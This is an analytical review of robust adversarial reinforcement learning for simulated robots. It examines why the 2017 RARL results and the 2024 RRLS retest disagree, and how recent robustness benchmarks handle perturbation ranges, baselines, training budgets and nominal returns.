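In 2017, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) seemed to improve a robot's performance even without disturbances. In 2024, it scored below standard training on three of the five robots in RRLS. The results differ partly because the 2017 claim is about return in the nominal environment, while the 2024 loss is an average over 1,000 altered environments. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because RARL also did well when the 2017 study altered mass and friction.

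### The original experiments

Pinto and colleagues set up a game in which the policy and the adversary see the same state at every step and act at the same time. The policy chooses joint torques and the adversary chooses forces. Whatever reward the policy earns, the adversary loses. Training works as follows:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, collect episodes and improve the policy.
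3. Hold the policy fixed, collect new episodes and improve the adversary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

The adversary has to keep learning because the policy could overfit to a fixed opponent. Its forces act at points the researchers chose, such as Hopper's foot, both the walker's feet, and HalfCheetah's torso and feet. On Hopper, the trained adversary pushed the foot upward while it was on the ground, which reduced its grip. A slippery floor has a similar effect, so training against these forces could plausibly help the policy handle changes in friction.

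The base algorithm was TRPO, with settings chosen by grid search. The team trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, for 100 iterations on pole balancing and 500 on the other tasks. These are the returns of each method's best policy without any disturbance:

| Task | TRPO | RARL | Nominal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | −351 |
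| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | 4 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | 24 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 | −436 |

The claim that RARL beats its baseline even without an adversary is based on a different measure, the average over all 50 runs. By that average, RARL was ahead on all four tasks other than pole balancing, including Swimmer and Hopper, where its best policy was slightly behind.

Both results can be true because RARL's returns on Hopper varied much less between runs. If returns are normally distributed, the best of 50 runs is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. For example, if TRPO averaged 2,500 with a standard deviation of 500, and RARL averaged 3,000 with a standard deviation of 260, their best runs would score about 3,625 and 3,585. RARL's best run would score 40 lower than TRPO's even though its average was 500 higher. Whether robust training appears to lower returns can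 therefore depend on whether a team trains one policy or keeps the best of 50.

Plain TRPO also left room for improvement. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of its training runs on the walker task produce stable walking. TRPO's best HalfCheetah policy earned less than half of the 12,135 that RobustRLlib uses as an expert return, although the environment versions differ. RARL may have appeared to add robustness without reducing ordinary performance largely because it made learning more reliable.

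The team tested the policies under disturbance by freezing each one and training a new adversary against it. RARL did better, as expected, since its policies had trained against similar adversaries. The team then varied the robots' masses and friction, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah varied both together. RARL scored higher at most combinations. The paper presents all these results as graphs, with the test ranges on the axes, and gives no average over a range to compare with the RRLS figures.

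### The RRLS retest

Zouitine and colleagues rebuilt RARL on TD3 and tested it in RRLS under the same altered masses and friction as the other methods. The t values again come from Welch's test. Positive values favour RARL, and values beyond about 2.2 in either direction are significant.

| Robot | Average, TD3 | Average, RARL | t | Worst case, TD3 | Worst case, RARL | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
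| Ant | 2,600 | 4,651 | 4.3 | −124 | 960 | 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 | 207 | −7.1 | −546 | −212 | 3.9 |
| Hopper | 733 | 276 | −3.7 | 69 | 170 | 5.1 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,533 | 104,765 | 0.6 | 64,577 | 67,822 | 0.4 |
| Walker | 2,965 | 2,493 | −1.1 | 114 | 360 | 2.8 |

According to the paper's text, HumanoidStandup is the only robot on which RARL did not have a lower average return than TD3. But the paper's table also shows a higher average on Ant, and that result is much stronger. The higher average on HumanoidStandup and the lower one on the walker could both be due to chance. RARL's average was therefore clearly lower on two robots and clearly higher only on Ant.

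In the worst case, RARL beat TD3 on all five robots, and on four of them the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. RARL's worst-case scores are still poor. Its return of 170 on Hopper is about 5% of an expert's, and its negative return on HalfCheetah means the robot failed at its task. Zouitine and colleagues cite RARL as an example of how robust methods can produce policies of little practical use. The HalfCheetah result supports that view, but on Ant RARL raised the average return by 79%.

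They also tested each RARL policy against the adversary it had trained against. The Hopper policy earned about 1,040 and the walker policy 3,450, both well above their averages under altered physics. As with NR-MDP, the nominal returns were probably at least as high.

The HalfCheetah policy earned −74 against its adversary, so it did badly in every reported test. RRLS limits RARL's forces to between −3 and 3 along each axis. If the unit is newtons, 3 is about 5% of the weight of HalfCheetah's torso, which should not make running impossible. Training may simply have failed on this robot. (The paper lists these force ranges but does not state which adversary settings produced its scores.)

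### Other retests and later variants

Other groups have also found better nominal performance after adversarial training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) introduces ROLAH, a method that trains against a group of adversaries, and reports that adversarial training beat the baseline even when training and test conditions were the same. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) found that their robust method often outperformed non-robust methods when there were no disturbances. They suggest that an adversary helps the policy explore.

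Curi and colleagues trained RARL for 1,000 episodes, then froze the policy and trained a new adversary against it, as the 2017 study had done. RARL's return under that adversary was poor on the simulated robots. They attribute this to RARL's need for more data, although it had already trained for five times as many episodes as their own method.

In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues trained PPO against a single adversary and found no consistent gain under altered mass and friction. Their adversary changed the robot's motor commands instead of applying forces, and they suspect that RARL's carefully chosen force points explain the different result. The RRLS results give some reason to doubt this explanation, because the benchmark's force set for Hopper also applies force at the foot, as the 2017 study did, and RARL still had a lower average than TD3.

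The example of a robot that learns to lean into the wind suggests a more general explanation. The strongest adversary may need to switch unpredictably between several strategies, which a single standard network cannot represent. A policy that keeps compensating for one pattern of forces would have a lower return in any test without those forces, including tests in the nominal environment.

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) compared RARL with PPO, SAC and the multiple-adversary method of Vinitsky and colleagues. RARL learned more slowly. It performed slightly better than the others under a sustained external disturbance, but PPO performed best under a brief one.

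Researchers still use and modify the method. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating scheme to small uncrewed aircraft, with PPO in place of TRPO. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the policy, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. Its own variant, which controls the adversary through a ratio of cost to disturbance, improved robustness to forces and altered mass, most clearly in balancing a double pendulum. Training against forces can therefore help with changes in mass, but the benefit varies by task.

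RobustRLlib includes RARL on both PPO and TRPO, with forces of 5 newtons on the walking and running robots. In the maze and the car-racing game, Chen and colleagues gave the policy a warm-up period and set the adversary's force to zero with 25% or 50% probability, which should make the adversary less likely to overwhelm the policy.

The individual RARL scores appear only in charts. The closest figure in the tables is the paired gain of 6.6 points. This is probably the average of DR-SAC's gain over SAC and the gain of RARL's PPO version over PPO, since the benchmark's six standard algorithms don't include plain TRPO. If so, RARL could have scored below PPO only if DR-SAC had beaten SAC by more than 13.2 points. RARL therefore probably improved on its baseline under these perturbations, most of which were much milder than those in RRLS.

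### Which change explains the reversal?

Several things changed between the 2017 and 2024 studies:

| | 2017 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base algorithm | TRPO | TD3 |
| Baseline | Plain TRPO, tuned by grid search | Plain TD3, default settings |
| Training length | 500 iterations on most tasks | 5 million steps |
| Runs per method | 50 | 10 |
| Test perturbations | None; new force adversary; mass and friction | Three masses or friction values at once |
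| Summary | Average and best nominal return; graphs for other tests | Average and minimum over 1,000 environments |

The change in how returns are summarized could reverse the result even if the policies were identical. RRLS reports no nominal returns, so its RARL policies could have matched TD3 in the nominal environment and still had a lower average under altered physics.

The type of perturbation is a weaker explanation, because both studies trained against forces and tested on altered mass and friction. The size of the changes may matter more. A push on the foot can imitate a slippery floor, but it poorly imitates a torso with 3% of its normal mass, the lower end of the RRLS range for Hopper. But plain TD3 also trained only at the normal mass, so such extreme tests explain the loss only if they hurt RARL more than TD3.

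The base algorithm could matter in two ways. First, TRPO's unreliable runs left RARL plenty of room to improve on the 2017 baseline, and TD3 may have left less. Second, TD3 learns from stored experience, which in RARL comes largely from encounters with older versions of the adversary, while TRPO and PPO learn from fresh episodes against the current one. Stale experience could destabilise training, which would fit the HalfCheetah result, but none of these studies tests the idea.

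Training length may have contributed on the walker, where RARL leveled off only near the end, but it is harder to see how too little training would explain the large gain on Ant. The strength of the adversary's forces may also have mattered. As Lanier and colleagues point out, methods like RARL assume that someone has already tuned the set of permitted disturbances, and a limit that suits Ant may not suit HalfCheetah.

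To separate these explanations, a study could train plain TRPO, TRPO with RARL, plain TD3 and TD3 with RARL, using the same forces throughout. It would save each policy at 5 million and 10 million steps and run it in the nominal environment, against a new force adversary, over the 2017 ranges of mass and friction, and on the RRLS grid. The possible results point to different causes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
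| --- | --- |
| Both RARL versions match their baselines in the nominal environment and lose only on the RRLS grid | Test perturbations and summary score |
| Only the TD3 version loses, including in the nominal environment | Base algorithm |
| RARL's loss shrinks between 5 and 10 million steps | Training length |
| RARL beats TRPO at 5 million steps but not at 10 million | Undertrained baseline |

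A further group trained with random forces of the same size would show whether the adversary's aim matters or whether any varied experience helps.

Ten runs per method would be enough to detect losses as large as those on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The walker would need about 60 runs, given the variation between runs in RRLS and a target of 80% power. If Zouitine and colleagues kept their HalfCheetah policies, they could check whether RARL had learned to run at all by running those policies in the nominal environment, with no new training.

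## Do the shared benchmarks built since 2023 solve these problems?

The shared benchmarks solve part of the problem. They let researchers test many methods under the same perturbations, which was rare before 2024. But users still have to make several of the choices that affect the measured cost of robustness, and none of the benchmarks makes the loss in nominal performance a main result.

### One-off tests

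For years, most teams that proposed a robust method also designed its tests. The 2017 RARL study used five tasks, the 2020 study of false sensor readings by Zhang and colleagues used nine, and a 2023 study of robust packing used one, fitting boxes into a container. Zouitine and colleagues cite a 2022 review, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* by Moos, Hansel and colleagues, when they argue that the lack of standard benchmarks makes results hard to reproduce and compare. Gu and colleagues add that one-off tests can be narrow or overfitted to the method they test.

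An earlier attempt at a shared test came from Google. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. They also released the Real-World RL suite, which adds adjustable perturbations to the DeepMind Control Suite, a popular set of simulated control tasks. When they combined several obstacles in one environment, two leading learning methods failed quickly, even at mild settings. Chen and colleagues count no robust methods in the suite's evaluation, so it showed that standard policies were fragile but did not measure the trade-offs of making them more robust.

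### How the benchmarks work

RRLS covers six simulated systems, with one, two or three uncertain masses or friction values. The user picks a system and a set of parameters, and the benchmark supplies the range for each parameter. For training, the software can draw random values from those ranges, let an adversary set them, or let an adversary interfere with the robot's actions. In the last case the robot carries out a weighted mix of two actions:

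executed action = α × policy's action + (1 − α) × adversary's action

For testing, a function builds an evenly spaced mesh over the parameter ranges. At the default spacing, the mesh has 10 environments for one parameter, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Zouitine and colleagues chose a standard mesh because results can vary with seemingly minor factors, including which test environments a team picks.

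Robust-Gymnasium, which Gu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, is more like a construction kit. It has over sixty tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and teams of cooperating agents. The user builds a test in three steps:

1. Choose a task.
2. Choose what to disturb (the agent's observations, the rewards it sees, its actions or the environment) and how, for instance with random noise or an adversary.
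3. Choose when the disturbance acts: at every step or only at intervals, and either throughout training and testing or in testing only.

Disturbing rewards only during testing does not affect a finished policy's behavior, because the policy is no longer learning from them. Chen and colleagues therefore apply reward noise during training in RobustRLlib and then test the policy in the nominal environment.

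RobustRLlib supplies learning methods as well as tests. It includes six standard methods and 17 robust ones, though some of the 17 are versions of the same method. RARL and domain randomization each appear with two base algorithms, and ATLA and RSC each have an online and an offline version.

The tests use 273 perturbation configurations: 220 for the headline scores, 44 for testing each family of perturbation separately, and 9 for testing combinations. Many settings are counted twice, once for online methods and once for offline ones. The repeats include 72 settings on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker and another 22 on Hopper, so at most 179 settings are distinct.

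Each RobustRLlib configuration records what changes, by how much, how often the software redraws it and which seed controls the draw, so another team can recreate it exactly. Chen and colleagues generally train each method with five seeds, freeze the final policy and run 20 episodes per condition, using the same test seed for every method. On the humanoid and drawer tasks, they use three training seeds and 128 episodes.

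Two other benchmarks address related problems. *ODRL* (2024), by Lyu, Xu and colleagues, studies learning across a source and a target environment with different physics. Each environment can be a live simulator or a fixed dataset. Because the learner gets experience from the target, ODRL measures adaptation to a known change, not robustness to an unknown one. In its experiments, no method did best under every kind of change. RoAd-RL, the June 2026 library from Mohan and colleagues, attacks the sensor readings of ordinary policies and tests filters that might protect those policies.

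| Benchmark | What it perturbs | What it compares | Robust methods evaluated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRLS, 2024 | Masses, friction, forces, actions | Robust training methods built on TD3 | 4 |
| ODRL, 2024 | Physics | Methods that learn from a source and a target environment | 0 |
| Robust-Gymnasium, 2025 | Observations, rewards, actions, physics | Standard, robust, safe and multi-agent methods | 4 |
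| RoAd-RL, June 2026 | Observations | Filters added to trained policies | 0 |
| RobustRLlib, October 2026 | Observations, rewards, actions, physics, delay, appearance and goals | Online, offline and safe robust methods | 17 |

The last column follows the count by Chen and colleagues, which leaves out filters such as those in RoAd-RL.

### What each benchmark fixes

Chen and colleagues compare the benchmarks by how many robust methods and kinds of perturbation each one covers. This helps readers choose software, but the cost of robustness depends more on the evaluation choices below. This table omits ODRL because its learners are supposed to see the target environment, so holding out a perturbation would defeat the benchmark's purpose.

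| Choice | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib | RoAd-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation range | Fixed | Left to the user | Fixed list of settings | Five attack limits |
| Held-out families | None reserved; some methods train on the test ranges | Left to the user | None reserved; some methods train on the tested factors | Policies train without attacks |
| Adversarial tests | Policy against its own training adversary | Left to the user; the paper tries a language model | Gradient-based attack on observations; simple attacks on actions | Three gradient-based attacks |
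| Nominal return | Not in the results tables | Reported after training with noisy rewards | Measured, but not part of the headline score | Used to scale the scores; not listed for each filter |
| Baseline | TD3 for every method | Left to the user | Matching base algorithm for 10 of 14 methods in the main tests | Same policy without a filter |
| Training budget | 5 million steps | Left to the user | Depends on the base algorithm, with exceptions | Varies by agent |
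| Tuning rule | None stated | None stated | No common rule; some methods keep their official settings | Library defaults |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 3 to 5 | 5, or 3 on the humanoid and drawer | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation over runs | No method stated | 95% bootstrap intervals for average gains | None in the results table |

RRLS is the strictest about ranges and training length. RobustRLlib does the most to report uncertainty, with bootstrap intervals that correctly resample whole training runs. RoAd-RL has the most closely matched baseline, since it uses the same policy with and without a filter, but it has only one trained policy for each algorithm and task.

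### Too much freedom to choose

If a benchmark had sixty tasks and each allowed only three targets for disturbance, there would be 180 combinations to test, even before anyone chose the size or frequency of the disturbance. A team could try many of them and report only those where its method did well.

Suppose a robust method and a standard one are equally good in each of 20 settings, and each measured difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the robust method will appear about 9 points better in its most favourable setting and about 9 points worse in its least favourable one. Two studies could therefore both use Robust-Gymnasium and report opposite results by choosing different settings.

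Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect the evaluation. They kept the design open because earlier tests covered too few tasks and usually only one kind of disturbance. They also suggest an order of difficulty, from random noise to adversaries and from simple robots to complex ones, but this order does not cover how large the disturbances should be.

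Their own experiments show why a common interface is not enough for a fair comparison. They tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, mainly with noisy observations and actions. They tested OMPO, a method designed to handle changes in physics, on Ant and Hopper with altered gravity, wind or body shape. Three other robust methods, including ATLA, ran on two robot-arm tasks. The settings also amount to 3 million training steps for PPO but 300,000 for OMPO. These experiments reveal weaknesses in individual methods, but they never compare a robust method with its base algorithm on the same task, so they can't be used to calculate the cost of robustness.

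One of the disturbances would also be hard for another team to repeat. Gu and colleagues gave a language model the robot's state and recent rewards and prompted it to produce a slightly altered state, which lowered PPO's return on Ant more than uniform noise did. A team that used a different language model would be testing against different disturbances, even with the same prompt. To make the test repeatable, researchers would need to fix the model version or save the altered states, but saved states would no longer change in response to a new policy's behaviour.

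### Fixed tests can be tuned to

Fixed ranges prevent a team from picking a favourable test afterwards, but they also let the team know the test in advance. RRLS explicitly distinguishes between methods that learn only from the nominal environment and methods that can sample the whole uncertainty set, and it implements only the second kind. According to the paper, the first kind performs worse because it cannot use experience from the altered environments. This restriction is sensible if engineers know what will vary, but it excludes methods such as OTP, which never simulates the physical changes it will face.

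RRLS also has no separate validation set. A team can test 30 versions of a method on the mesh and report the best score from those same tests. Vinitsky and colleagues showed in 2020, using Hopper, that a large lead on familiar tests can almost disappear on held-out ones.

The same problem could develop in RobustRLlib, because its full list of settings is public. By default, policies are trained in the nominal environment and perturbations are introduced only in testing, but domain randomization and RARL are exceptions because they need perturbations during training. New methods could also train directly on the listed gravity and motor settings. A good remedy would be to keep the public list for development and reserve another family of perturbations for a final test. New values of the same parameters would be a weaker check, since a policy trained on gravity from 0.6 to 1.4 times normal has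 effectively been trained for a test at 1.25.

### Official settings bring old differences with them

RobustRLlib often keeps the settings originally released with each method. Chen and colleagues do this to keep their results comparable with the original ones, and because a method may perform badly under other settings for reasons unrelated to its design. But the original settings were never meant to make different methods comparable.

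Like ATLA, some of the offline methods train for longer than the methods they are compared with. Nine of the 12 offline methods train for 1 million updates on every task. RORL gets 3 million on the three walking and running robots and on a task where a robotic hand opens a door, and RAMBO gets 2 million on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues chose RORL as the strongest offline robust method for their combined tests, but some of its strength may come from training for three times as many updates as the standard methods.

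RFQI is a different kind of exception. It is evaluated on its best saved policy, while the other methods are evaluated on the policy they have at the end of training. Chen and colleagues say that applying the common rule to RFQI would break its mechanism. Even so, the exception means that a bad final policy need not lower RFQI's score, as it would for the other methods.

Official settings can switch off the mechanism being tested. RAMBO makes a policy robust by adjusting a learned model of the environment to produce unfavourable outcomes, and a weight controls how strongly it does so. In RobustRLlib that weight is 0.0003 on most tasks but zero on the walker. RAMBO's result on the walker therefore doesn't measure what this adjustment contributes, but it still counts towards the average for robust methods.

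The distinction between robust and standard methods is also not sharp. MOPO, one of the six standard methods, lowers the predicted reward wherever its learned model is uncertain, which steers the policy away from unfamiliar situations. This may help it under perturbation, which would reduce the measured gain of the robust methods.

RRLS has fewer mismatches because every method builds on TD3, uses the same network design and trains for 5 million steps. But Zouitine and colleagues took M2TD3 from its inventors' code and TD3 from a separate library, and each TD3 update learns from 256 stored steps while each M2TD3 update learns from 100. It is hard to predict which method this favours, but the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the worst-case objective.

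RobustRLlib matches methods more closely in its humanoid and drawer tasks, where all five build on PPO and have the same total number of interactions within each task. ATLA still divides its interactions between the policy and the adversary. Running the main tests with official settings would show which released method works best, and repeating them with matched budgets would show how much its robustness mechanism contributes.

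### Weak attackers

None of the published protocols trains a new adversary against each finished policy, which is the strongest kind of test for false sensor readings. RobustRLlib tests observations with the maximal action difference attack, which failed to reveal the weakness that Robust Sarsa exposed in the standard walker policy in 2020. A policy that passes RobustRLlib's test could therefore still be easy to defeat.

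The attack may also work less well on policies with a memory, such as ATLA-SA, the leader under sensor errors. Chen and colleagues write that the attack needs a network without a memory. Two of the five sensor tests use it, so it is unclear whether they were as hard for ATLA-SA as for the others. The other three use random noise and do not have this problem.

RRLS does use trained adversaries, but it tests RARL and NR-MDP each against the adversary it trained with. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the two methods by these results because the adversaries have different powers. Training a new adversary with the same powers against each policy would give a fairer comparison, but it would take much more computation, which may be why a benchmark designed for everyday use leaves it out.

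### Nominal return would be cheap to add

Measuring the loss in nominal performance in RRLS would take very little extra work. Each policy already runs for 5,000 test episodes, so another 100 at the reference values would increase the testing by 2% and require no new training. On Hopper, these episodes would also cover the normal torso mass, which the mesh leaves out.

RobustRLlib already has the data to show how much nominal performance robust methods lose, because Chen and colleagues test the nominal setting of every physical factor alongside the 220 perturbed settings. They leave the nominal results out of the headline score because that score is meant to measure performance under perturbation. A table of each robust method's nominal return minus its base algorithm's, with the same bootstrap intervals, would show the loss directly. With five runs per method, those intervals would probably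 be wide for any single task.

One experiment in Robust-Gymnasium does measure nominal return. Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with noise added to its rewards, then tested it without noise. They suggest that training with disturbances may improve performance in ideal conditions. If the effect is real, it would apply to noisy rewards, not to altered physics or false sensor readings. The result could also mean that PPO trained without noise had not reached its best return.

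### Have researchers adopted them?

A benchmark makes studies comparable only if different teams keep its settings. So far, benchmark designers have borrowed ideas and software from each other more than test conditions. Gu and colleagues, who built Robust-Gymnasium, described RRLS as the only earlier benchmark built specifically for robustness. They cited it for the uniform noise that is one of their default options, but did not adopt its mass and friction ranges as a standard test. Chen and colleagues kept Robust-Gymnasium's interface for random disturbances but wrote a new list of settings, even though two of them had also worked on Robust-Gymnasium.

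As a result, the same robot faces different tests in each benchmark. The main published tests on HalfCheetah are:

| Benchmark | Tests on HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- |
| RRLS | Friction from 0.25 to 10 times the reference value, with altered torso and thigh masses |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Random noise in observations, actions or rewards |
| RobustRLlib | Gravity, body dimensions or motor strength from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal |

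A method could do well in one row and badly in another without the results contradicting each other. Even when two benchmarks vary the same quantity, they can use different ranges. Robust-Gymnasium's examples for Ant set gravity between about 1 and 2 times normal, so they leave out the weaker gravity that makes up half of RobustRLlib's gravity tests.

Research papers also reuse only parts of the shared benchmarks. The 2024 studies of IWOCS and of time-constrained adversaries used the same scoring formula as RRLS, but the scores are comparable only if the ranges and training lengths also match. In 2025, Foffano and colleagues reported the nominal returns that RRLS leaves out, but trained M2TD3 for less than a third as long as RRLS did.

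These cases are too few to show how widely other groups use RRLS or Robust-Gymnasium. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released on October 26, 2026, is too new to judge. The most useful sign of adoption would be papers from unconnected teams that keep a benchmark's default settings and report the nominal returns of both the robust policy and its baseline.
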